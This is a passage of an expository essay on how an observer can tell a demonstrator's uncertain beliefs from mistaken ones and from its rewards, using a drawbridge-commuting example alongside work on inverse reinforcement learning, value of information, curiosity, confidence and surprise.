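If the bridge happens to be open all season, though, both of them take it every day, so their routes never differ. Noisy choices would give the observer a faint clue, because after the first crossing the bridge's advantage grows from 10 minutes to 30 for Ines but stays at 10 for Karl. If a 10-minute advantage leads people to take the better route 73 percent of the time, the softmax rule implies that a 30-minute advantage would raise this to 95 percent. The observer would need to watch many first trips to notice the change.

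Ines and Karl can also differ on the first trip if they look ahead. Suppose both put the chance of "open" at 30 percent. The bridge route would then take 45 minutes on average, so for a single trip both would go the long way. If Ines has two trips to make and tries the bridge first, the first trip takes 45 minutes on average and the second takes $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 40 = 31$. The total is 76 minutes, against 80 for taking the long route twice, so she tries the bridge, while Karl still goes the long way.

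The equivalence can fail even if nobody learns anything, as long as the same unknown affects the outcome more than once. Suppose Ines and Karl can each choose between $50 and a bet that pays $100 if the bridge is open on both of the next two days. Ines gives that a probability of 0.6, so the bet is worth $60 to her and she takes it. Karl gives it $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, so he takes the $50. A driver who has to brake ten times on the same ice faces the same kind of bet.

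Finally, Ines and Karl may choose differently if they can buy information. At 60:40, the $5 phone call would save Ines an average of eight minutes on one trip, so she calls if she values her time at about $0.63 a minute or more. Karl's decision depends on when he thinks chance determines the outcome. If he thinks it happens after he leaves, he won't call. If he thinks it happens at dawn, the call is worth as much to him as to Ines for one trip, but over a season he would call every morning, while she would call only once.

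Choices about what to learn can reveal a mistaken starting belief. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) considers people who incur a cost for information before they choose. In a benchmark case without hidden differences in taste, an observer can in principle recover these people's prior, whether or not it is correct. But the observer must first identify their tastes, which, according to the paper, is hard to do completely when the prior is unknown.

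The trip after a closure is good evidence against Karl's belief only if the traveller's tastes don't change. Perhaps the traveller who switches to the long route agrees with Karl about the bridge but hates returning to a route she has just found closed. An observer who allows rewards to depend on the previous day's events can explain any sequence of trips this way.

She might also be certain of a different law, under which chance decides the first day's outcome and every later day repeats it. Her forecasts would match Ines's on every trip. They would disagree only about whether anyone could have known the outcome before the season began.

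### Three numbers for eighteen unknowns

So far the observer has known what Ines and Karl want. Rawat and Rust show how much harder the inference becomes when both rewards and beliefs are unknown. They compare the number of unknowns with the number of facts that perfect data would supply.

In a problem with three states and two actions, an observer with unlimited data learns three numbers, which are how often the demonstrator takes the first action in each state. The frequencies of the second action follow from these. Her rewards are six unknown numbers, one for each action in each state. Her believed dynamics add 12 more, because each of the six state-action pairs can lead to three next states, and any two of those probabilities determine the third.

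Three observed numbers therefore have to determine 18 unknown ones. (Rawat and Rust's own formula gives 22 unknowns. It adds the discount factor, counts all 18 transition probabilities, and measures rewards relative to one action in each state, which leaves three.)

The count also assumes that the demonstrator trusts one model. If she were unsure which of two to trust, the observer would need 12 more numbers for the second model and one for her odds of one against the other. But her choices would also change as she learned, so the observer would see more than three frequencies.

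Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a result that makes the problem concrete. Pick any numbers $v(s)$ at all for how much the demonstrator values being in each state. Then exactly one reward produces both those values and her observed choices:

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

Cao and colleagues assume that $p$ is the true dynamics and that the observer knows it. But their proof requires only that the demonstrator plans with $p$, so it also holds if $p$ is a false belief of hers. An observer can therefore assume any beliefs and still find rewards that fit her choices perfectly. The walk past the noodle shop, where a weaker belief required a stronger taste, was a mild case of this.

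Setting every $v(s)$ to zero gives the simplest solution. If the traveller takes the bridge 73 percent of the time and $\sigma = 1$, her rewards are $\log 0.73 = -0.31$ for the bridge and $\log 0.27 = -1.31$ for the long route. These rewards describe someone who never considers where her actions lead. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume a demonstrator like this.

The observer can improve the odds by adding data or assumptions:

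| What the observer has | Observed choice frequencies | Unknown rewards | Unknown beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One environment and no assumptions | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Correct beliefs, by assumption | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Known rewards, one task | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Known rewards, four tasks | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Two environments, correct beliefs | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Two environments, unknown beliefs | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| The demonstrator's own stated beliefs | 3 | 6 | 0 |

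An observer with too few observations can't find a unique answer without making further assumptions. Having the required number doesn't guarantee one, because some observations may repeat what others already show.

### Assuming that beliefs are correct

Assuming rational expectations removes all 12 unknown beliefs, but the six unknown rewards still outnumber the three frequencies. Economists often deal with this by treating the reward of one action in each state as known. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a study of serial fiction that sets a reader's reward for quitting at zero. They call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong value gives wrong rewards even though the model fits the choices perfectly.

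This approach doesn't distinguish an unsure demonstrator from a mistaken one. It assumes that nobody is mistaken about the dynamics, and when the observer treats the true dynamics as known to the demonstrator, it also rules out her being unsure about them. Algorithms that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating the dynamics, have the same problem because, as Rawat and Rust note, they implicitly assume rational expectations.

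In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) calls it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people's expectations are generally even close to correct. People trying to learn the true probabilities face the same difficulties as economists, who often fail to work them out. Labour economists' models have often assumed that teenagers know how much schooling raises earnings, although the economists themselves disagree about it.

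The assumption can reverse a conclusion. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what college would earn them, but the researcher assumes they take it into account. Manski showed in earlier work that the researcher may then conclude from their choices that they don't care about the financial return.

Some economists use weaker assumptions. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a method by An, Hu and Xiao for problems with a final period, in which rewards and transition probabilities must stay constant over time. The approaching deadline then provides extra data, because someone with fixed tastes and beliefs may still choose differently with one period left than with five. For problems without a final period, An, Hu and Xiao assume that people have correct beliefs about one of the state variables. These methods can recover a mistaken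 belief along with the rewards, but they treat the belief as fixed over time, which fits Karl but not Ines, who revises hers after one trip.

### Knowing the goal

Even when the rewards are known, there are 12 unknown beliefs and only three frequencies to infer them from. Each new task adds three frequencies and no new beliefs, which helps explain why Reddy and colleagues fit several tasks at once.

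Professional tennis, where the goal is clear, comes close to the ideal case. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) calculated that most elite servers could win significantly more games by changing where they aim. Nadal, for instance, won 71 percent of his service games against Djokovic and could have won 91.5 percent if Djokovic hadn't adjusted.

To find out why, Anderson and colleagues estimated two sets of probabilities for each server. Both sets included the chance that a serve in each direction would land in and the chance of winning the rally if it did. They based the first set on what happened. For the second, they also required the server's choices to be sensible given the probabilities, and interpreted the result as his beliefs. They concluded that the servers' main problem was false beliefs about their own and their opponents' strengths, rather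 than an inability to work out the best serve.

The beliefs the researchers inferred depend on how far ahead they assumed the servers were thinking. If Nadal was planning for the whole game when he served to Federer, his choices imply that he expected to win only 64 percent of his service games, when he actually won 79 percent. If he was thinking only about the current point, they imply that he expected to win 81 percent. Of the ten pairings the researchers studied most closely, planning for the whole game best explained the choices in one, planning for the point did so in four, and thinking only about the current serve did so in three. A model that didn't assume sensible choices did best for the other two. So even here, the observer has to decide whether the server's working goal is the game, the point or the serve.

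Researchers can separate beliefs from rewards when they know the goal, but this study doesn't distinguish unsure players from mistaken ones. Anderson and colleagues assume that the players have finished learning and describe each server's beliefs by one set of probabilities. A server torn between two views of his opponent would, by the one-step equivalence, choose his next serve as if he were sure of their average.

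The tests by Anderson and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the players had finished learning. The chances of success looked stable from game to game, but the servers' strategies did not. The researchers take the shifting strategies as further evidence that the servers weren't playing optimally, but players who were still experimenting would probably shift strategies too.

A reviewer also worried that a player may know something the researchers don't, such as how tired he is. A server protecting a sore shoulder could look mistaken to an observer who knows less than he does. Anderson and colleagues accept that their model leaves this out, but say their alternative strategies would still win more often on average.

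### Watching in more than one environment

A second environment can separate a belief from a preference. Suppose the observer gradually shortens the long route to see when a traveller stops using the bridge. If she cares only about time and thinks the bridge has a 0.6 chance of being open, she switches when the long route drops below 30 minutes. But if she also dislikes the bridge as much as a five-minute delay, she switches at 35. An observer who didn't know about this dislike would conclude that she thought the chance was 0.5.

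Now suppose that, because of roadworks, a closed bridge means it takes her 80 minutes instead of 60. She switches at $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 80 + 5 = 43$ minutes. Adding 20 minutes to the time for a closed bridge has moved her switching point by eight minutes, so she must give "closed" a probability of $8/20 = 0.4$. The observer can then work out that the other five minutes come from dislike.

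Cao and colleagues prove more generally that if two demonstrators have the same rewards but face sufficiently different dynamics, or care about the future to sufficiently different degrees, their choices determine the rewards up to a constant. Adding the same amount to every reward never changes a choice. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact condition for two environments and another for three. In practice, the environments need to differ substantially, because otherwise small errors in the estimated choices can cause large errors in the rewards.

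These results assume that the observer knows the true dynamics and that each demonstrator plans with them. Without that assumption, the second environment adds three frequencies but 12 unknown beliefs, so the unknowns outnumber the frequencies by even more than before. The bridge example worked because the traveller's belief about closures stayed the same when the travel times changed.

Ines and Karl would still look alike, because on any single trip they switch at the same point however the observer alters the travel times. To tell them apart, the observer has to vary what Ines and Karl have already seen, for example by watching one trip after an open day and another after a closure.

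### Asking people what they think

Manski's solution is to ask people what they believe. He illustrates the need for this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as a sign that people value fairness.

Manski imagines six types of proposer, one for each combination of two sets of preferences and three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Some care only about their own money, and the others care equally about both players' money. With $10 to divide, the selfish types would offer $2.50, $5 or $5, depending on their beliefs. The fair-minded types would offer $5, $5 or $6.67. So four of the six types would offer half, including two that care only about their own money.

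If the proposers had stated the odds that the other player would accept each offer, the experimenter could have separated their beliefs from their preferences. Economists have asked survey respondents for similar probabilities about job loss, future income and lifespan since the early 1990s.

Ines and Karl would both answer 60 percent to the usual question of how likely the bridge is to be open tomorrow. A second question would tell them apart: if the bridge is closed tomorrow, how likely is it to be open the day after? Ines would say zero, and Karl would say 60 percent again. Manski also suggests letting people answer with a range of probabilities, which would help those who can't settle on a single number.

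Of the remedies here, asking a well-chosen pair of questions is the easiest way to tell an unsure demonstrator from a mistaken one. But the observer must be able to question the demonstrator, which rules out animals and most recorded data, and people may not act on the beliefs they report. The Lunar Lander players noticed that the game wasn't doing what they intended, yet they flew as if they trusted their sense of the controls.

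### Beliefs that no choice has tested

An observer who knows a demonstrator's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do next, even if the demonstrator's beliefs about everything so far are correct. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments. The system has the exact success rates for its current patients, 40 percent for treatment A and 60 percent for treatment B. The observer knows these rates too, and knows that the system's goal is for treatments to succeed.

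Now some patients start taking a second drug that improves their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models of the disease that both fit everything anyone has observed. In one, the second drug changes A's success rate to 20 percent and B's to 80 percent. In the other, the rates become 80 percent for A and 40 percent for B. Nothing in the system's past behaviour shows which model it uses, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

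A system that trusted the wrong model would make no visible mistake until the new patients arrived, just as Karl makes none while the bridge stays open. Its first choice after they arrived wouldn't reveal how confident it was. A system evenly split between the models would expect A to succeed 50 percent of the time and B 60 percent. It would therefore choose B, as would a system certain of the first model.

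Past behaviour still narrows the possibilities. In this example, the observer can work out that the system's expected advantage for B is between $-0.4$ and $0.8$, which isn't enough to rule out either treatment. If good blood pressure had been common among the earlier patients, the range might have been narrow enough to rule one out.

### Acting without an answer

An observer who can't tell which explanation is right may still have to act. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that most methods pick one of the rewards that fit the choices and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit. They treat the dynamics as known, but an observer could apply the same idea to combinations of beliefs and rewards.

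The traveller who paid $5 to phone values her time at $0.83 a minute or more if she gave "open" a probability of 0.7, and at $2.50 or more if she gave it 0.9. Suppose the observer can't tell which probability she gave, but is sure that her time isn't worth more than $3 a minute. An assistant has to decide whether to take a $20 toll road that would save her 10 minutes. If her time is worth only $0.83 a minute, paying the toll loses her $11.70. If it's worth $3, refusing loses her $10. Refusing is the cautious choice because its worst-case loss is smaller, but an assistant that assumed 0.9 would have paid.

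## Whether gathering information and hedging reveal acknowledged uncertainty

Ines might pay to phone about the bridge when Karl wouldn't, so a call seems to be a good sign that a traveller knows she is unsure. A traveller who doesn't call may still be unsure, because she may have no reason to call.

### What the call is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting, without subtracting its price. For a demonstrator who could learn the true state, and whose belief is $b$, it is

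$$\text{VOI} = \sum_s b(s)\max_a R(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

The first term is the reward she expects if she learns the state and then picks the best action for it. The second is the reward she expects if she chooses now. A belief-state planner pays to learn the state when the difference is greater than the price.

Without a call, the traveller expects the bridge route to take $10p + 60(1-p)$ minutes. The long route takes 40 minutes, so the bridge is her best guess when $p$ is above 0.4. The call helps only if the answer changes her plan. If she would otherwise take the bridge, it saves her 20 minutes when the bridge turns out to be closed, so she phones only if $20w(1-p)$ exceeds 5 dollars. If she would otherwise take the long route, it saves her 30 minutes when the bridge turns out to be open, so she phones only if $30wp$ exceeds 5 dollars.

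At $w = \$0.50$, both conditions hold only when $p$ is between 1/3 and 1/2:

| Her probability of "open" | Best guess | Average minutes the call saves | Value of the call | Does she phone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Long route | 6 | $3.00 | No |
| 40% | Either | 12 | $6.00 | Yes |
| 45% | Bridge | 11 | $5.50 | Yes |
| 60% | Bridge | 8 | $4.00 | No |
| 90% | Bridge | 2 | $1.00 | No |

A traveller who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the bridge is open is quite unsure, but she drives there without calling. If she valued her time at less than about $0.42 a minute, she wouldn't call however unsure she was, because the call saves at most 12 minutes on average.

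Information is most valuable when the decision is closest, which may not be when the demonstrator is most unsure. For example, the doctor who treats anyone with at least a 10 percent risk of a heart attack gains the most from a perfect test when the patient's risk is 10 percent. He would then accept a test up to nine tenths as burdensome as an unnecessary treatment. For a patient at 50 percent, he would accept one at most half as burdensome as an unnecessary treatment, because he is going to treat the patient anyway and the test can only spare him a needless treatment.

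### Calls are better evidence than silence

Suppose an observer knows that $w$ is $0.50 and thinks a traveller is equally likely to be certain that the bridge is open or to be unsure. If she is unsure, every value of $p$ is equally likely, so she calls one time in six. If she is certain, she never calls. A call would therefore show that she is unsure, but the absence of a call raises the probability that she is certain only from 50 to 55 percent.

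Noise makes the call less conclusive. If travellers who see no point in calling still do so 2 percent of the time, a call raises the probability that she is unsure to about 90 percent.

An agent may not seek information even when it is completely ignorant. The forgetful agent that retained nothing stopped looking at the object in the maze, although it had no idea which arm to choose. A call reveals doubt only about what the traveller asks about, as with the traveller whose map was out of date.

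### Taking the safe route

A hedge limits the damage if things turn out badly. The long route is a hedge because it always takes 40 minutes. But on a single trip, someone like Karl takes it at the same odds as someone like Ines, so we can't tell from the choice whether a traveller thinks there is anything to find out.

She may also just dislike long delays. At 50 percent, the bridge route takes 35 minutes on average, so a traveller who minds every minute equally takes the bridge. But if the harm of a trip grows with the square of its length, the average harm is $(10^2 + 60^2)/2 = 1{,}850$ for the bridge route and $40^2 = 1{,}600$ for the long route, so she takes the long route with the same belief.

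Someone who is wrongly certain that the bridge is closed also takes the long route, so a safe choice doesn't rule out a confident false belief.

Some hedges are more informative. If she leaves for the bridge an hour before an appointment ten minutes away, she probably thinks the bridge might be closed. But people buy fire insurance even when they know how common fires are. Such hedges rule out certainty about the outcome but not about the odds. Phoning can rule out both, because if she already knew the odds, asking about a drawbridge that has yet to lift would tell her nothing.

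Attitudes to risk can also shift for reasons unrelated to beliefs. According to *The availability of non-instrumental information increases risky decision-making*, people take more risks when they can get information about the outcome afterwards, even though it is no use to them.

### Recognising someone who wants to know

A phone call is easy to recognise as information gathering, but other kinds, such as the student's walk past the first food truck, often look like ordinary movement. Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2023) tested whether people can tell from someone's movements what she is trying to learn, in *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*.

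Researchers filmed 16 players shaking a closed box to guess what was inside. In one round the players had to say whether it held 5 or 15 coins, and in the other whether it held a ball or a cube. Another 100 people then watched two silent videos of the same player, one from each round, and judged which was which. The viewers were right 76 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

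In a harder version, only 4 of 18 players got both answers right. The observers still judged 66 percent of the videos correctly, and they did well even with players who got both answers wrong. Observers can therefore recognize an attempt to learn even when it fails.

Observers might have told the rounds apart by the contents of the box, so the researchers next put the same 20 small cubes in it both times. Observers were right 64 percent of the time, and were just as accurate when they knew almost nothing about the task. When the researchers asked another group why people were shaking the boxes, 75 percent of the answers mentioned finding something out.

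However, all the players were unsure, and the observers only had to work out what they were unsure about. They didn't have to tell whether someone was shaking a box to learn something or for another reason. *Learning or doing?* (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2024) addresses that problem, since a person shaking a container may want to find out what is inside or to shuffle the contents.

### Feeling unsure and looking again

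People are usually less confident when they are less accurate, which makes it hard to tell whether low confidence or low accuracy leads them to look for more information. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making*, separated the two with a task in which participants judged whether a group of coloured shapes was, on average, more red or more blue. In one condition, the average colour was close to the boundary between red and blue, while in the other it was further from the boundary but the shapes varied more in colour.

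People were equally accurate in both conditions but less confident when the shapes varied. When 20 participants could get more information before answering, they did so more often in the condition where they felt less sure. A preregistered replication with 50 people gave the same result. Since accuracy was the same, people seem to have sought more information because they believed they were less likely to be right.

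In a follow-up by Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, participants earned 5 points for a correct answer, lost 5 for a wrong one, and gave up 1 to take a second look at an easier version. The second look was therefore worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points, which is impossible for someone already over 90 percent sure.

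The researchers recorded participants' brain activity and trained a classifier to tell high from low confidence on trials that didn't allow a second look. The classifier also predicted when participants would choose a second look on other trials. But the researchers didn't reproduce the earlier gap in confidence between the two kinds of display.

That gap is also unusual. Rahnev (2026) notes in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* that most experiments of this type find the opposite, with people more confident about the stronger and more varied display. The explanation is still in dispute, so it is less clear why the 2018 participants felt less sure, but this doesn't undermine the finding that they looked more when they felt less sure.

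*The role of confidence in regulating pre-decisional information search in sample-based decisions* describes an experiment that directly lowered some participants' confidence. Those given misleadingly negative feedback went on to gather significantly more information than those given accurate feedback.

People also rely on their confidence when it is a poor guide. Guigon, Villeval and Dreher (2024), in *Metacognition biases information seeking in assessing ambiguous news*, found that people's confidence didn't predict whether they had judged a news story correctly, but was still the main influence on their demand for more information. An observer can therefore use someone's searching to infer how sure she feels, but not how likely she is to be right.

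### Feeling unsure and not looking

Some people seek less information than others when they feel equally unsure. Schulz, Rollwage and colleagues (2020), in *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, asked people which of two flickering boxes contained more dots. After making a first guess and rating their confidence, participants could give up 5 or 20 points for a clearer view that they knew would help. A correct final answer earned 100 points, so the view was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by more than 5 or 20 percentage points, respectively.

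People generally looked more when they were less confident and when looking was cheaper. But among the 370 participants, those who gave more dogmatic questionnaire answers looked less, even though their first guesses were about as accurate as other people's and made with no more confidence. A second study with 364 people found the same pattern.

To see why, Schulz and colleagues modelled each decision to look as

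$$P(\text{look}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{confidence} + \beta_2 \times \text{price})\big)}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a person's general willingness to look, and the other two numbers measure how much her confidence and the price affect whether she looks. For most people $\beta_1$ was negative, meaning that confidence made them look less. More dogmatic people had a lower $\beta_0$ and a $\beta_1$ closer to zero, so they looked less overall and their doubts had less influence on whether they looked. They differed most from less dogmatic people when they felt unsure. They also ended up with less accurate answers and less money, so better judgment about when to look doesn't explain why they looked less.

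The effect is small: differences in information search account for only about 1 percent of the variation in dogmatism. Still, *Rational inference strategies and the genesis of polarization and extremism* reports a link between dogmatism and reduced search in a different task. More dogmatic people only partly fit the definition of acknowledged uncertainty, because they represent their doubt but take less account of it when they choose. An observer who saw only their choices would think them more certain than they said they were.

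In other cases, people who seek less information are also more overconfident. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) gave 86 students patients' symptoms to diagnose. Some students had no extra medical information, some studied a list of diseases and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and some kept the list throughout. Those who studied the list only beforehand were the most overconfident. When students could ask for more symptoms at no charge, this group did so after 42 percent of their first diagnoses, compared with 60 percent in each of the other groups.

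But even the students who never saw the list turned down free information 40 percent of the time. Asking for more symptoms meant making another diagnosis and another set of ratings, so some of them may just have wanted to finish.

### Paying for news that can't help

Paying for information rules out certainty only if the demonstrator wants the information solely for the task. People often pay for information they can't use. In an experiment in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Bennett, Bode and colleagues, 2016), participants had an even chance of winning 20 cents in each round and had to wait for the result. They could watch either cards that gradually revealed whether they had won or cards that revealed nothing.

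The informative cards cost between 0 and 5 cents, which the researchers deducted from any winnings. Knowing the result early couldn't change it, so a planner who cared only about money would never have paid. The first 40 participants chose the informative cards in 44 percent of rounds, including rounds in which the cards were free, and gave up about 3 percent of their available winnings. A model in which people dislike remaining uncertain fit 37 of them better than one in which they cared only about money. In a similar study, *When knowledge hurts*, people accepted even a high level of pain in nearly half of trials to learn the result of a coin-flip lottery early.

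In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 565 people chose between gambles that did or didn't reveal the outcome in advance. On average, they would give up about 1 cent, or 17 percent of the average reward on offer, for this useless information. They would give up 1.06 cents when the outcome was uncertain and 0.72 cents when it was certain. In the certain case, some may have wanted confirmation of money they already knew was coming.

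Even someone who is certain may pay a little for an answer. But curiosity is still weak evidence of uncertainty, because people were willing to pay more when they had something to learn. This was generally true of both people who avoided risk and people who sought it, which gives curiosity an advantage over hedging as a clue. Curiosity is hard to use as a clue about one person, though, because the effect of uncertainty was statistically significant in only 14 percent of individuals.

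People can also call out of habit, without being unsure. A commuter might phone about the bridge every morning, even when she can see it from her window.

### When thinking takes effort

People sometimes gather information to save themselves some thinking. *Emotions as pragmatic and epistemic actions* recounts Kirsh and Maglio's example of Tetris players who rotate a falling block on the screen to see where it fits, because this is easier than rotating it in their heads, even though nothing about the block is hidden from them. In *Predecisional information search adaptively reduces three types of uncertainty*, Spektor and Wulff (2024) likewise found that some of the searching people do before a choice reduces uncertainty that comes from the difficulty of processing information.

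The effort of thinking can also make someone who understands the world look mistaken. The agent that Olivos-Castillo, Schrater and Pitkow (2025) study in *Frugal inference for control* has to stay near a target state, and it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t s_t^\top C_s s_t + a_t^\top C_a a_t + C_n\, I(s_t; b_t)\Big]$$

The first two terms penalise distance from the target and effort in moving. $I(s_t;b_t)$ measures how much information the agent's belief contains about the true state, and $C_n$ is the penalty per bit. When $C_n is small or errors carry large penalties, the agent applies Bayes' rule exactly. Otherwise it leaves some of its uncertainty unresolved and compensates by moving more.

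Olivos-Castillo and colleagues show that an agent that knows exactly how its world works can still behave as if it were doing perfect Bayesian inference under a mistaken model. One version of the agent gives too much weight to new observations and keeps reversing direction, while another relies on its own predictions and corrects itself slowly. Both kept a pole upright on a simulated cart equally well. An observer using inverse rational control could therefore wrongly attribute false beliefs to either version.

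### Trusting the wrong source

A demonstrator can also be wrong about how reliable a source is. Suppose a traveller thinks the bridge is 60 percent likely to be open and is certain that the person who answers the phone is right only 60 percent of the time. If he told her that the bridge was closed, her probability that it was open would fall to 50 percent, and the bridge route would still take only 35 minutes on average. She would take it whatever he said, so the call is worth nothing to her however much she values her time. If he is always right, she is unsure about the bridge and confidently wrong about the phone line.

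People also make the opposite mistake. In *How does explicit reliability guide choices?*, sources that were right 50 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss, still influenced people's choices, and people knew they were being influenced. Someone who paid for such advice would reveal both doubt about the question and misplaced trust in the answer.

### Changing the price and the usefulness

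An observer can rule out many of these explanations by varying what information costs and how useful it is while keeping the demonstrator's goal the same. Suppose the traveller always wants to cross quickly, and the observer has measured $w$ at $0.50 a minute by offering her time savings that were certain. If she gives "open" a probability of 80 percent, a reliable answer is worth $2 to her. The observer can make her several offers on different days, provided her belief about the bridge stays the same:

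| The traveller | Phone call before leaving, $1 | The same call, $5 | Phone call when it is too late to change route, $1 | Live picture of the bridge before leaving, $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks "80% open" | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Is certain that it is open | No | No | No | No |
| Is certain, but would pay $1.50 to have it confirmed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phones out of habit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
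| Thinks "80% open" but doesn't trust the phone line | No | No | No | Yes |

The late call can't save the traveller any time, so it shows how much she values knowing for its own sake. Without the live picture, the observer couldn't tell a traveller who distrusts the phone line from one who is certain.

Lowering the price gives a finer measure of her confidence. If she trusts the source but takes the bridge without paying $1 for an answer, she must think the bridge is at least 90 percent likely to be open. If she won't pay even 10 cents, she must think it is at least 99 percent likely.

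Raising only the stakes would be a worse test. Participants in *When knowledge hurts* wanted useless information more when more money was at stake, so an agent that looks more could simply be more curious. Higher stakes may still help reveal an agent that was limiting how much it thought, but the observer should raise them both when the information is useful and when it is useless.

A traveller who faces a known risk would refuse every offer in the table, just like one who is certain, but a hedge can help tell them apart. Suppose the observer offers a traveller a $1 policy that pays $10 if she can't cross. If she thinks there is a 20 percent chance of that, the policy is worth $2 to her on average, even if she believes no one could know the answer in advance. If she is certain that she can cross, it is worth nothing to her. A traveller who buys the policy but refuses all the information probably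 sees a known risk or trusts none of the sources.

Someone who feels unsure but seldom acts on her doubts could still look certain, and the observer might have to ask her how sure she is. Refusing every chance to gather information or hedge would not show that she was wrong, either. A traveller who knows that the bridge is open makes the same choices as one who is certain of it but mistaken, so the observer also has to check whether the bridge is open.

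## Whether reactions to correction reveal confident error

Two travellers drive to the bridge without phoning. One thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it is open, and the other is almost certain that it is. If they find it closed, the second traveller will be more surprised, so her reaction may indicate how confident she was. However, surprise, a change of belief and a change of behaviour are different reactions, and one often occurs without the others.

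### Surprise, belief and behaviour

Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, compare 18 mathematical definitions of surprise. The simplest, Shannon surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability someone gave to what happened. A closed bridge has a surprise of $-\ln 0.4 = 0.92$ for the traveller who said it was 60 percent likely to be open, and $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$ for one who said 99 percent.

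Suppose both travellers think the bridge opens on a fixed share of days and are learning what that share is. A Beta distribution can represent each belief as a tally of open and closed days. The first traveller's belief is Beta(3,2), so her forecast is 3/5, or 60 percent. The closure adds one closed day to her tally, and her forecast falls to 50 percent. The second traveller's belief is Beta(99,1), and her forecast falls from 99 percent to 99/101, or about 98 percent. She is far more surprised than the first traveller, but her forecast moves by about one percentage point instead of ten.

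A change in forecast is only one measure of a change of belief. Another is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new belief from the old one, which takes the whole distribution into account. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* notes that some researchers call this "Bayesian surprise" and others "model updating". It is 0.13 for the unsure traveller and 0.42 for the confident one. By this measure the confident traveller has learned more, because she now thinks closures are twice as likely, while the unsure traveller thinks they are only a quarter more likely. But the forecast determines which route is faster, and the confident traveller's has hardly changed.

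If neither can phone and each thinks only about the next trip, they will keep taking the bridge until their forecasts fall below 40 percent. The unsure traveller switches after three closures in a row, and the confident one after 148. Other beliefs about the bridge give very different results:

| What she believes about the bridge | "Open" before | Surprise at a closure | "Open" afterwards | Closures in a row before she switches |
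|---|---|---|---|---|
| It opens on some share of days, Beta(3,2) | 60% | 0.92 | 50% | 3 |
| It opens on some share of days, Beta(99,1) | 99% | 4.6 | 98% | 148 |
| It is open all season or closed all season | 60% | 0.92 | 0% | 1 |
| It is open all season or closed all season | 99% | 4.6 | 0% | 1 |
| It certainly opens at random on 60% of days | 60% | 0.92 | 60% | She never switches |
| It certainly opens at random on 99% of days | 99% | 4.6 | 99% | She never switches |

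So a surprise of 4.6 can be followed by an immediate change of route, a very slow one or none at all. The surprise also doesn't show that the traveller was wrong. If the bridge closes at random on one day in a hundred, the traveller in the last row was right about it, and she is right to go back the next day.

Shannon surprise may not match what people feel, either. In *Balancing New Against Old Information*, Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016) give the example of parking next to a green BMW with a 5 in its number plate, which is very unlikely but doesn't surprise a driver who had no expectation about the next car. They propose a measure that also depends on how committed a person is to her opinion. In another example, two colleagues each give a candidate a 25 percent chance of becoming chief executive. One strongly favours somebody else, while the other has no opinion. If the candidate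 wins, the first colleague is more surprised, although Shannon surprise is the same for both.

### When the world may have changed

The traveller with 99 open days in her tally would learn much faster if she thought the bridge's habits could change. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe how an ideal learner would then respond. She keeps two possible updates in mind. In one, nothing has changed, so she adds the closure to her existing tally. In the other, the old pattern has ended, so she goes back to her starting belief and adds the closure to that. Her new belief is a weighted average of the two, and the weight on starting again is

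$$\gamma = \frac{mS}{1+mS}, \qquad m = \frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability she assigns to a change on any given day. $S$ is the probability of a closure under her starting belief divided by its probability under her current one.

Suppose she started with no idea how often the bridge opened and gave a closure a probability of 0.5. Under her current tally, a closure has a probability of 0.01, so $S$ is 50. If she sees a 2 percent chance of a change, $\gamma$ is about 0.5. One closure then cuts her forecast from 98 percent to 65 percent, and a second cuts it to 28 percent. She switches routes after two closures instead of 148, sooner than the traveller who was unsure from the start does.

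People seem to adjust their learning in this way. Nassar, Bruckner and Frank (2019), in *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, had participants place a shield on a circle to block shots from a hidden cannon. In one condition, the cannon sometimes turned to a new position and stayed there. In the other, its aim drifted slowly and an occasional stray shot could land anywhere. After a surprising shot, participants moved the shield a larger fraction of the way towards it in the first condition than in the second.

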